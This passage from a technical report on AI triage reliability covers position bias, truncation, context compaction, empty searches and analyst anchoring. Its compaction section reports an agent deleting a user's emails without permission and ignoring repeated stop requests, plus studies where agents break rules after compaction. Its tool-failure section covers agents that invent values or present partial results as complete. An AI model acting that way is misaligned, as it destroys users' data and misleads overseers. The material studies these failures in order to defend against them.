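### What swapping and averaging can repair

If a model returns scores, averaging both orders removes a constant preference for one slot. If report X would lead report Y by *d* without any position effect, and the preferred slot adds *b* to a report's score, X leads by *d* + *b* in one order and *d* − *b* in the other, so its average lead is *d*. This works only if both reports receive the same bonus. If X gains *b*ₓ from being first and Y gains *b*ᵧ, the average lead is *d* + (*b*ₓ − *b*ᵧ)/2, which still includes half the difference between the bonuses.

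With many comparisons, an operator can instead estimate the bonus for coming first. *DIAL* (2026) does this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every candidate a strength θ. It adds a term *b* for the bonus, so the log-odds of choosing X over Y when X comes first are θₓ − θᵧ + *b*. Fitting the model to comparisons in both orders separates the strengths from the bonus.

Neither method makes a near-tie informative. When *d* is close to zero, removing *b* leaves a number whose sign may depend on a trivial difference in wording. If the model returns only a winner, and that winner changes when the order is swapped, each report gets one vote. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) notes that the two verdicts on such a pair are opposite, so their accuracies add up to one. If one report is more serious, one verdict is correct, but we can't tell which from the votes.

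Soumik (2026), in a different paper titled *Judging the Judges*, measured the effect of counting a flip as a tie. On ordinary pairs of answers, which people sometimes also rate as ties, this raised five judges' agreement with human ratings by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On pairs in which one answer was clearly better, agreement fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points according to the study's table, although its text says 3 to 13. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, which marks every tie on such a pair as wrong, whereas a triage system can send a tie to a person.

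Better prompts can prevent some flips. When Soumik combined swapping with step-by-step reasoning and a list of criteria, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on the ordinary pairs rose from 58.0 to 69.5 percent, and its ties fell from 32.8 to 12.5 percent of cases. But the same combination lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on the clear-cut pairs from 66.5 to 53.5 percent.

For severity scales, averaging over a few different orders gives most of the benefit of averaging over ten. Xu and colleagues measured how much averaging over ten orders improved the models' agreement with human ratings. Three orders achieved 70 percent of that improvement and five achieved 87 percent, while repeating one order ten times achieved only 8 percent. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. The improvement was clear mainly for models with a strong bias.

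Telling a model to ignore the order does not reliably reduce the bias. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the instruction barely changed the bias, but adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced it by about a third. In one of Padolsey's tests, an instruction to avoid position bias increased models' preference for the second option by 5 points.

Swapping the order of candidates also doesn't detect or correct a bias toward a feature of the candidate itself, such as its formatting. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred an answer formatted with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose. A well-formatted false report could therefore be ranked above a plainly written true one, and a swap test would classify the verdict as consistent because the false report would win in both orders.

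## What truncation removes and how it changes the verdict

Swapping, averaging and repeated readings can recover evidence that a model gave too little weight, but not evidence that truncation deleted before it reached the model. The operator may not know that anything was deleted, because several programs usually handle a case file before the model does, and each can have its own length limit.

### Where the cuts happen

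Truncation can first happen when software records an event, because many logging programs store only the first few hundred characters of a field. If the command that copied the customer database was long, the log could include the name of the database but not the address of the outside server, and no later program could restore the address.

The pipeline may apply a second limit when it builds the prompt. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may apply a third, and it commonly keeps the beginning. The server that runs the model can also have a limit. In January 2025, the programmer Simon Willison sent about 63,000 tokens of code to a Qwen model with an advertised window of a million tokens. The answer seemed to describe only the last file, and the usage report showed that the model had read 2,048 tokens, about 3 percent of the input. Ollama, the software running the model,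 used that limit by default at the time and had evidently kept the end of the input. When Willison raised the limit to 80,000 tokens, the computer ran out of memory, so an organization that runs models on its own machines may have little choice but to truncate long inputs.

Token limits also keep less text in some languages than in others. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), five models answered questions in English and Norwegian, with a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer. About 110 answers broke off without final punctuation, and 69 percent of these were in Norwegian, probably because Norwegian takes more tokens per word. An input limit would have the same effect. A moderation system that reads the first 500 tokens of every reported post would read less of a Norwegian post than of an English one.

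### Keeping the beginning, the end or both ends

Suppose the pipeline keeps the first 8,000 of the case file's 40,000 tokens. If the decisive 150-token passage is equally likely to start anywhere, the chance that it survives whole is

(8,000 − 150 + 1) / (40,000 − 150 + 1) ≈ 19.7 percent,

or about one in five. Keeping the last 8,000 tokens gives the same chance. Keeping 4,000 at each end gives 19.3 percent, slightly less because the passage can now straddle either of two cuts. If the verdict depends on two passages in unrelated places, such as a login from a new country and a large file copy, both survive only about 4 percent of the time.

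Which end the pipeline keeps therefore hardly matters for a randomly placed passage, but it can matter in real files because they have a layout. Suppose the pipeline joins its sources in a fixed order: logins, e-mails, chat messages, help-desk tickets and finally server commands. If it keeps the beginning, it will drop the server commands from every long file, and the model will miss every theft that only those commands reveal, however high the average survival rate across all kinds of evidence.

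Sorting the file by date, oldest first, produces a different blind spot for each rule.

| Part kept | Records the model receives | How an intruder could hide the theft |
|---|---|---|
| First 8,000 tokens | The oldest | Wait until the file already holds 8,000 tokens |
| Last 8,000 tokens | The newest | Add 8,000 tokens of routine activity afterwards |
| First and last 4,000 tokens | The oldest and the newest | Add 4,000 tokens of routine activity afterwards |

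Keeping both ends here halves the work for an intruder who strikes after weeks of ordinary records. Keeping both ends makes more sense when the layout is predictable. In *FirstPass*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a scientific paper would need extra rounds of revision. Each input consisted of the paper followed by the exchange between its authors and reviewers. When an input was too long, they gave 55 percent of the available space to the beginning and 45 percent to the end, with a visible marker at the join. This preserved the abstract and the latest reviews. They report that this worked better than keeping only one end, but give no figures.

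An operator can avoid choosing which end of the file to cut by reading it in overlapping chunks or by replacing older text with a summary (compaction), though a summary can also lose evidence.

### Missing evidence or short input?

Models often use the middle of a long input least reliably. Arjmandi (2026) points out in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* that the middle still isn't necessarily the safest part to remove, because a passage that is hard to use may contain the answer. The study also tested whether models do worse after truncation because the input is shorter or because the evidence is gone.

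The main test used BABILong, a benchmark that hides simple facts, such as who went to which room, among passages from books. Arjmandi shortened 240 inputs in two ways. One method removed the middle regardless of its content, and the other removed only book text and kept every factual sentence. The table shows the share of correct answers with the full input and after each method cut it to a nominal 25 percent of the original length.

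| Model | Full input | Middle removed | Only irrelevant text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.921 | 0.308 | 0.950 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.717 | 0.283 | 0.733 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.333 | 0.158 | 0.429 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 0.279 |

(Arjmandi ran the full inputs once for each method. The table gives the first run, and the second differed by at most 0.012.)

Only removing the middle lowered the scores; removing irrelevant text did not, so shorter input alone doesn't explain the drop. Removing irrelevant text clearly helped the two weaker models and made no clear difference to the two stronger ones. Removing the middle lowered GPT-5.5's score the most because it had the most correct answers to lose, so using a better model doesn't protect against truncation.

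The comparison is flawed because a quarter of the inputs contained no book text, so the selective method had nothing to remove and left them at full length. The longest inputs give a cleaner test. On questions that needed a single fact from about 32,000 tokens, removing the middle lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.95 to 0.30, while removing the irrelevant text lowered it only from 1.00 to 0.95. These scores come from 20 questions, but the gap is too large to be chance.

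Arjmandi also found that after the middle cut to 25 percent, all the factual sentences remained in only 0.8 percent of inputs. That figure overstates how often the answer was lost, because most questions depend on just a few of those sentences. GPT-5.5 still answered 31 percent correctly, though perhaps some by guessing. A second benchmark, GraphWalks, gives a better measure. It asks models to follow links through a long list, and the cut left the answer derivable in 26 percent of inputs. The four models' scores fell from between 0.58 and 0.70 on the full lists to between 0.23 and 0.29 after the cut.

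Some evidence consists of a pattern across many records, so there is no irrelevant text to remove. In a third benchmark, Oolong, models had to find the most or least common label in a long list. Arjmandi scored each answer against the correct one for the shortened list, and truncation made no clear difference to accuracy. But when the middle was removed and only a quarter of the list remained, the correct answer for the shortened list matched the one for the whole list only 73 percent of the time. A security model could likewise correctly count 12 failed logins in a truncated log when the complete log has 400.

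An operator can't directly copy the selective method, because it relied on knowing in advance which sentences mattered, and finding those sentences is the task in triage. GPT-5.5's 0.950 is therefore what a perfect filter could achieve on these artificial tests. Even a filter that keeps the right passage may remove something useful. On a benchmark of long conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.112 although the selective cut had preserved the exchange in question. Arjmandi suspects that the surrounding turns had helped.

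### What "front-truncated" means

Sadanandan and Behzadan directly compared keeping different parts of a text, but their advice contradicts their results. They gave MedGemma 1,000 medical research questions to answer "yes", "no" or "maybe", each with all, part or none of the abstract of the paper that answered it. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter version.

| What the model received | Name in the study | Accuracy |
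|---|---|---|
| Whole abstract | Full context | 45.8% |
| Last half of the words | Back-truncated | 44.5% |
| Concluding sentences | Results only | 41.9% |
| Five sentences sharing the most words with the question | Salient top-5 | 40.1% |
| No abstract | Question only | 34.5% |
| Central half of the words | Middle-truncated | 33.9% |
| Introductory sentences | Background only | 28.9% |
| First half of the words | Front-truncated | 13.8% |

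Keeping the last half of the abstract preserved almost all of the accuracy, while keeping the first half made the model far less accurate than giving it no abstract. The study calls the first-half version "front-truncated", which can also mean that the front was removed. A later table repeats the names and scores without the descriptions, and Sadanandan and Behzadan use the other meaning when they discuss the results. They conclude that the model relies on the opening of the text, and recommend that operators "truncate retrieved context from the end, not the beginning". Doing so would keep the beginning, as in the version that scored 13.8 percent.

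The methods section also defines back-truncation as keeping the final half, and the other rows fit that definition, so the error is probably in the advice and not the descriptions. The concluding sentences alone gave 41.9 percent and the introductory ones 28.9 percent. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 40.0 and 19.8 percent. Abstracts usually report their results late, so the final half usually contains the answer. This isn't true of every document. For a security report that opens with a summary of the incident, keeping the beginning would probably work better.

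The 13.8 percent is still unexpectedly low. The model scored twice as high on the introductory sentences alone, which the first half also contains, so the missing results can't fully explain it. Perhaps ending partway through a sentence lowered the score. A version cut at a sentence boundary scored 30.3 percent, although the study doesn't report which part it kept. The model may also have mostly answered "maybe", which is correct for only about 11 percent of the questions in this collection. That would matter in triage, because a pipeline can send "maybe" answers to a person, whereas a confident wrong answer gives no sign that it needs review.

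Current models may not show effects of this size either. "Yes" is correct for about 55 percent of the questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored higher than MedGemma, even when MedGemma was given the whole abstract.

Names for truncation methods are also inconsistent across studies. Sadanandan and Behzadan use "middle-truncated" to mean that the middle was kept, whereas Arjmandi's middle cut removed it. A setting name such as "keep the last 8,000 tokens" avoids this confusion. An operator can check what a setting keeps by putting one unusual word in the first line of a test file and another in the last, then seeing which, if either, appears in the text the model receives.

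### Two audits of hidden limits

Truncation can also corrupt the tests that measure how well a system works. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, used a small language model to judge whether other models had answered questions about Indian financial regulation correctly. The judging program had undisclosed limits of 600 characters for the question, 300 for the reference answer and 500 for the answer under review. Pall removed the limits and repeated 449 judgments in which they had shortened the reference or the answer. The judge changed 52 verdicts (11.6 percent), accepting 19 answers it had rejected and rejecting 33 it had accepted.

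The changes went both ways and mostly canceled out, so the share of accepted answers across all 4,128 judgments fell by only about a third of a percentage point, too little to notice in the overall score. Pall did not repeat the judgments with the old limit in place, so a few of the 52 changes may have had another cause, though the judge ran at the setting that minimizes random variation.

The program that saved the models' answers had also truncated them before the judge saw them, keeping only the first 200, 300 or 500 characters, depending on the model. Pall found that 554 answers, or 13.4 percent, were exactly as long as the saving limit allowed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure was 31.1 percent. Removing the judge's limit could not restore the unsaved text. The same check works on a security log. If many entries in a field have exactly the same length, especially a round number like 200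 or 500, a program is probably truncating them.

The second audit comes from *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), which tested whether a small classifier could tell from a language model's internal vectors which of two replies a person had preferred. The two conversations in each pair were the same except for the final reply. After truncation to the first 384 tokens, 649 of the 8,000 pairs were identical. Truncation had removed the only difference in 615 of them, and the other 34 had been identical from the start.

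The classifier scored the identical pairs as exact ties, and the test counted every tie as an error. Excluding those pairs raised accuracy from the 56.5 percent Kirin had reported earlier to 61.5 percent. When Kirin kept the end of the text instead, only the 34 true duplicates were still identical. Overall accuracy was then 60.6 percent, the same as if Kirin had kept the old cut and counted each tie as half right, so most of the apparent loss came from the scoring. A longer limit reduced the problem but did not remove it. In a separate set of 8,552 pairs, 125 were identical at 768 tokens and 68 at 1,024.

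Identical inputs cause the same problem for any reader, whether it is a classifier like Kirin's or a model that gives verdicts in words. If a harmful file and a harmless one become identical after truncation, a model that answers consistently must either miss the harmful one or raise a false alarm on the harmless one. This could realistically happen with automated alerts, since many open with the same long template. Operators can count how many files differ before truncation but match after it, even without knowing the correct verdicts.

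### Do models notice a gap?

When a model finds nothing suspicious, the right conclusion depends on how much of the file it has read. Suppose 3 percent of files like the flagged employee's contain a theft, and a reader never overlooks one in the text it receives. If it reads the whole file and finds nothing, the probability of a theft drops to zero. If it reads a randomly chosen fifth and finds nothing, the probability is still

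(0.03 × 0.8) / (0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97) ≈ 2.4 percent.

The probability that the case is real is above 2 percent, the threshold for escalation when a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so the case should still go to an analyst. A model that doesn't account for having received only a fifth of the input will probably dismiss it.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with an easier task, in which models saw a text alongside a copy with parts missing and had to name the missing parts. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to program code. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model names most of the missing parts and little else. In the excerpt of the results that Willison reproduced, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on had the best average, scoring 95.4 on sequences, 87.3 on poems and 30.9 on code changes. GPT-4.1 averaged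 49.3. Small gaps were harder to find than large ones, so four missing lines in a log may be harder to notice than a longer cut.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models were much better at noticing additions than omissions. They scored between 86.2 and 99.5 on inserted text, depending on the kind of material, and an average of 56.9 percent lower on omissions. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism is responsible, because a missing passage has no keys for a query to match. Placing placeholders at the gaps improved the scores substantially, which fits this explanation.

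Those models are well over a year old, and current ones may be better at comparing two versions. But a triage model normally gets only the shortened version. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which appeared in August, examines this harder situation in clinical notes written by AI. In one case, a critical examination finding appears twice in the transcript and twice in the note. The researchers made two altered versions of the note, removing the finding in a different way in each. An LLM judge that assessed each note as a whole approved the original and both altered versions. Checking each fact separately identified the missing finding in one altered version, and a physician who didn't know how the note had been altered agreed.

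Checking facts one by one helps because it replaces an open question ("Is anything missing?") with a specific one ("Is this finding in the note?"). An operator could similarly ask whether the file contains server commands for every day of the three weeks. But a checklist covers only what somebody expects to find, and nobody can list an unknown intruder's actions beforehand.

The software that shortens a file can record exactly what it removes. It can put a marker at the cut, as Singh and colleagues did, and state how many records are missing and from which dates. Because someone could type a fake marker into an e-mail, the pipeline should also store this information outside the file's text. The pipeline can then block automatic closure of a shortened case, whether or not the model detects the gap.

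### Judging answers that break off

Models detect missing text much more easily when they can compare a truncated text with the complete version. In 2025, Soumik shortened 25 long answers to about 40 percent of their length and asked five judges to compare each with its original. The judges preferred the complete answer in 88 to 100 percent of cases. Three of the five generally preferred longer answers, which would have favored the complete versions. But Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred shorter answers when the extra length added little, also chose the complete ones. The complete answer always came first, though these judges had shown almost no preference for either position when comparing identical answers.

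Choosing the better version is also easier than identifying what the other one lacks. A judge needs to notice only one missing point to prefer the original, whereas AbsenceBench required models to name everything that was gone. Soumik's cuts removed more than half of each answer, so the result provides little evidence about small omissions.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues had five LLM judges score answers one at a time. The answers came from small models trained to coach dental hygiene students. The researchers compared the scores of 35 answers that had hit the output limit with those of 365 complete answers. Granite-4.2-30B gave both groups nearly the same score for correctness, 0.936 and 0.935. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the truncated answers slightly higher for completeness, 0.807 compared with 0.781, which the researchers count as a failure.

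That criticism may be unfair to the judge. Nearly all the shortened answers had already given their feedback and then run on into repetition or unrelated text, so the limit removed little of value. All five judges lowered their scores for following instructions in response to the rambling, by between 0.17 and 0.68. This shows that they could recognize a bad ending, but the experiment didn't test whether they would notice the loss of something important.

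In triage, an output limit can also cut off the model's verdict. Reasoning models are especially prone to this because their private reasoning often counts toward the limit. In *Same question, different history* (2026), GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23 percent of cases under its default settings. Switching off the reasoning raised that to about 95 percent.

When a model's output is cut off, the recorded verdict depends on the program that reads it. In an example from Sadanandan and Behzadan, MedGemma starts to work through four possible diagnoses, beginning with option A, tuberculosis, which it calls rare in children. The output reaches the 256-token limit during option B, and the program records the answer as A, although the correct answer was D. Step-by-step reasoning lowered MedGemma's accuracy from 47.6 to 41.9 percent in that study, and such truncation may account for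 part of the drop.

Singh and colleagues' program instead replaces an unreadable answer with the most common label in its data. This default is reasonable for predicting how long a paper's review will take. But in a triage system, where the most common label is usually "dismiss", it would close every case whose verdict the model did not finish writing.

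## What happens when summaries or empty searches replace the evidence

A model can miss evidence even when no file has been truncated. It may work from a summary that omits the decisive lines, or it may search the logs, find nothing and conclude that nothing happened. Software can mark where it truncated a file, but in these cases there is no cut to mark.

### How compaction works

A model that works on a case for hours can fill even a large context window. The program that runs it, called a scaffold, then compacts the session by replacing the earlier material with a summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. When the session's token count reaches a threshold, typically 90 to 95 percent of the window, the scaffold asks the model to summarize its work so far. It then starts a fresh context with the system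 prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the summary and a request to continue. At the next compaction, the model summarizes that summary along with the newer material, so a detail missing from the first summary stays missing unless the model finds it again.

Suppose a model investigating the flagged employee's account reads the lines about the copied database early and assumes the copy is a backup. It may then write only "routine database backup" in its summary. If the model later finds a list of the company's approved servers, it no longer has the destination address to compare with the list.

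### The deleted emails

The best-known case of loss through compaction concerns an instruction rather than evidence. On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote that an agent had begun deleting her emails without permission. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on the user's computer. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she says she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but she says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction in the process.

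Yue's account is the only source for the cause, though there is little reason to doubt it. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) both rely on it, but they differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the database entry mentions only an attempt to delete emails. Yue had also tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she might have missed one and had not figured that part out. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it three times to stop.

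In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation under controlled conditions. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox to review and a similar instruction, and compacted the session once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. They then sent a scripted message asking the agent to continue, which did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent).

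Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Deletions may have persisted partly because a summary can also change the task. Wang and colleagues describe one session in which the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary presented the task as deleting promotional emails and spam.

### What compaction drops

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found the same effect in a wider range of models. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. With the rule in view, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 percent of sessions. In a separate test, the rate reached 78 percent after four compactions.

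To find out whether the summary or the acting model caused the violations, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 percent of sessions when it used its own summary and in 53 percent when it used one written by DeepSeek-V4. These figures come from only 15 sessions each, but they suggest that an operator should choose the summarizing model as carefully as the one that returns the verdict. Reinserting the rule word for word after every compaction reduced violations to zero. This worked better than it did in the inbox experiment, perhaps because Chen's sessions ended with a single request, while the email agent had to keep working through an inbox.

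Summaries lose some kinds of information more often than others. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries lost 6 percent of the users' requirements for the product, but about 36 percent of their instructions on how to work or what to leave alone. A model can continue working without those instructions, but not without the requirements. In triage, a summary would probably keep the question of whether an account shows signs of theft, but it might lose an instruction not to close the case before checking where the data went.

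Salle and colleagues also gave models a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the request for a summary asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Part of the increase could come from the mix of models, if the models that summarized most often also dropped the most rules.

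These losses had little effect on the scores. Forcing earlier compaction made no measurable difference to task performance for the two models with the largest context windows, because they could reread their own files. A triage agent can likewise search the original logs again, but only if something in the summary gives it a reason to. Scores did not improve when the scaffold saved the full history to a file and gave the model its location.

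Position also affects what summaries keep. In the broader tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17 percent of users' side instructions on average, and usually more of those given late in the session. The researchers attribute this pattern to the summary request coming directly after the last turn. Far more survived when a small model read only the user's messages to list the constraints, and the scaffold attached that list to each summary. This preserved more than 90 percent of them. If a triage pipeline keeps the case file separate from the operator's messages, this method also keeps rules in an intruder's e-mail off the list.

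All three studies measured the loss of instructions, and none measured how often a summary drops a decisive piece of evidence. Summaries may preserve evidence better than instructions, since they are supposed to record findings. But they are unlikely to include log lines that looked routine when the model read them.

### Hierarchical summarization of activity logs

An operator may also summarize because nobody could read the full record. In February 2025, Anthropic's safeguards team described how it monitored customers who used Claude to operate computers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explains the method in two stages.

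First, a model reads one interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world effects. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, assesses possible harm, and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns one of several harm levels defined in its instructions, which determines whether people review the report. Reviewers who agree that a report looks concerning read the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

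Combining the summaries can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a scheme that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and the difference may be visible only across many requests. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though its instructions had not mentioned such attempts.

Staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough and 98 percent complete enough for deciding whether there was harm. Summaries with minor defects could still pass, and an average over all interactions does not measure how often a summary omits the one detail that matters. In a 400-token summary of the 40,000-token case file, the 150-token passage about the database would take up more than a third of the space if the model copied it out,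 so at best it will become a short phrase. If the first summary omits the theft, the report on the user will omit it too, and reviewers who start from the reports will have no reason to open the original.

This method still avoids some of the problems of compaction. The model receives the definitions of harm again with each request, so they cannot be lost over a long session. Each first-stage summary comes directly from the original text, and the citations let a reviewer return to that text.

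### When a search finds nothing

An agent that chooses its own searches can end up with no evidence. Tsegai and colleagues measured what happens then by having GPT-4.1 investigate their 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded logs, using five common agent designs.

| Design | Procedure | Attacks missed | Missed when no search returned records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | A few searches, then a verdict | 40.4% | 80.0% |
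| ReAct | Each result guides the next search | 51.6% | 98.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Majority vote over three ReAct runs | 54.2% | at least 88% |
| Self-Refine | Criticizes and revises its own verdict | 51.1% | 96.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Answers checking questions, then revises | 70.2% | at least 88% |

(The overall rates for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from the study's other figures.)

When at least one search returned records, Direct-Prompt missed only 27.6 percent of attacks, ReAct 30.3 percent and Self-Refine 37.6 percent. Empty searches may not have caused the whole difference, since attacks that leave few records may be harder to recognize. But they were clearly a poor reason to close a case. Across the five designs, 1,148 investigations found no records and dismissed the alert, and 211 of them (18.4 percent) concerned attack alerts. Attacks made up 18.0 percent of all alerts,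 so an alert closed after only empty searches was about as likely to belong to the attack as one picked at random.

How reassuring an empty result should be depends on whether the search would have found something if the attack were real. Suppose again that 3 percent of files contain a theft, and that a search for large outgoing transfers returns records in 60 percent of thefts and 10 percent of harmless cases. If it returns nothing, the probability of a theft falls to

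(0.03 × 0.4) / (0.03 × 0.4 + 0.97 × 0.9) ≈ 1.4 percent,

which is below the 2 percent threshold for escalation. But if the agent searched the wrong week, it would probably have found nothing either way, so the probability stays near 3 percent and the case should go to an analyst. The agent sees the same empty result in both situations.

If an intruder erases the logs, even a well-chosen search can come back empty. *SoK* (2026), a review of how intrusion detection systems reason about time, recommends reporting a claim as undetermined rather than negative when the available evidence cannot settle it.

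### Failed and incomplete searches

A search can also fail, or return only some of the matching records. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made the tool return nothing usable. With their standard prompt, the model never misreported the outcome when the tool signaled an error. When the tool signaled success but had blanked out the value, the model misreported the outcome in 45.3 percent of cases, for example by inventing a number. When the results were empty, it did so in only 8.1 percent. Triage agents probably do worse with empty results, because "no records" is a plausible answer when the question is whether an account did anything suspicious, but not when the question is what its balance is.

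Incomplete results are hard to notice because the part that arrives looks normal. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into the tools of four agents. When a tool returned partial data, the agents presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3 percent of runs, compared with 15.3 percent when the system denied them permission. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total. The correct total was $48,750. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes a model that received five calendar events from a search and treated them as the complete list, although the tool's description gave five as the maximum.

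The software around the model can remove much of this ambiguity by labeling every result. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes separate labels for a value, an empty match, a failed lookup and outdated information. If a required item has no current value, the system must withhold its conclusion or pass the case to a person. The source's coverage determines whether an empty match may count as proof of absence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) likewise limits any claim of absence to the material searched.

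Liu and Wang enforce a similar rule with a program that supervises the model. The program logs failed searches but does not count them as evidence, and it accepts a verdict, including "harmless," only if the model cites a finding that supports it. Without the program's record of competing explanations, two of the larger models they tested called incidents harmless in 25 and 37 percent of the cases that needed a response.

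### A separate challenger and judge

Having the model review its own verdicts increased errors in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly added false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65. With Chain-of-Verification, the model escalated only 67 attack alerts, down from 121. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had found no new records since its first verdict, so it had only reinterpreted what was already in its context.

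Tsegai and colleagues then built a different system, AIDA, which separates these tasks. An investigator model decides what to search for, and an ordinary program runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. The investigator then proposes a verdict and cites its evidence. In a separate request, a challenger receives the proposal and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge weighs both sides and either decides or orders another round of searches, up to a maximum of three. The judge can escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of an attack, and can dismiss one only if there is a positive reason to think the activity harmless or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing the alert.

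On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1 percent of attacks and escalated 18.4 percent of all alerts. Only 12 of the escalated alerts were harmless.

The challenger and the judge probably contributed little to the lower miss rate. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigator alone missed 4 of 54 attacks, and so did the complete system. On the full set, the judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time to dismiss a harmless alert that the investigator had chosen to escalate. The two extra roles may have reduced false alarms, from five to one on the subset, but the overall improvement there was too small to distinguish from chance.

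The investigator's instructions are a more likely explanation. They tell the model that wrongly dismissing an alert is worse than wrongly escalating one, that finding no related events doesn't show an alert is harmless, and that it should try other searches when the first ones find little. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation, whereas the five earlier designs searched about equally before either decision. An operator might get most of the benefit from the investigator alone, which used less than a fifth of the tokens.

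### How varied were the attacks?

The 225 attack alerts in the sample had little variety. Two detection rules, both triggered by web requests that the server had rejected as errors, produced 220 of them and none of the harmless alerts. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have beaten AIDA without searching any logs, missing only 2.2 percent of attacks and raising no false alarms.

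That comparison is unfair to the model, which investigated each alert separately and never saw the correct labels. In a real network, broken links and faulty software would also trigger the two rules. But the comparison does show that the 3.1 percent miss rate measures how well AIDA detects one kind of activity, an outsider probing a website. The investigator's instructions specifically mention scanning and reconnaissance, and the researchers had adjusted them using 170 other alerts from the same recording. AIDA missed four of the five alerts from other stages of the attack. The finding about empty searches also rests almost entirely on web probing.

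Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on a second recording with a wider range of attacks. Of its 337 alerts, 20 were attack alerts, and AIDA caught 19 of them. For the one it missed, the investigator had searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so the search returned only the original alert. The challenger and the judge worked from the same incomplete evidence and agreed to close the alert.

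## How order effects in models compare with anchoring in human analysts

Human analysts also settle on explanations too early, and psychologists have studied this habit for decades. Language model researchers have borrowed their vocabulary, especially the word "anchoring". But the word describes a pattern of behavior, which a model and a person can show for different reasons. The choice of remedy depends on the reason, since a break may help a tired nurse but does nothing for a model.

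### Anchoring, primacy, confirmation bias and premature closure

Anchoring originally referred to an effect on numerical estimates. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among participants who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

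*On Psychology of AI* (2025) recounts a 1946 experiment on primacy, the tendency for earlier information to influence a judgment more than later information. The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge a person from a list of descriptive words, ordered from favorable to unfavorable or the reverse. Participants' impressions mostly followed the words that came first.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favored explanation and to discount evidence against it. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, point out that it requires a hypothesis, whereas even a meaningless number can act as an anchor. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis without enough information. In the case of the flagged employee's account, the four patterns might look like this:

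| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Anchoring on a number | The alert opens with a risk score of 20 out of 100, and the analyst's own estimate stays close to 20 |
| Primacy | The analyst reads the whole file but gives the early, routine records too much weight |
| Confirmation bias | The analyst assumes the copy was a backup and searches only for backup schedules |
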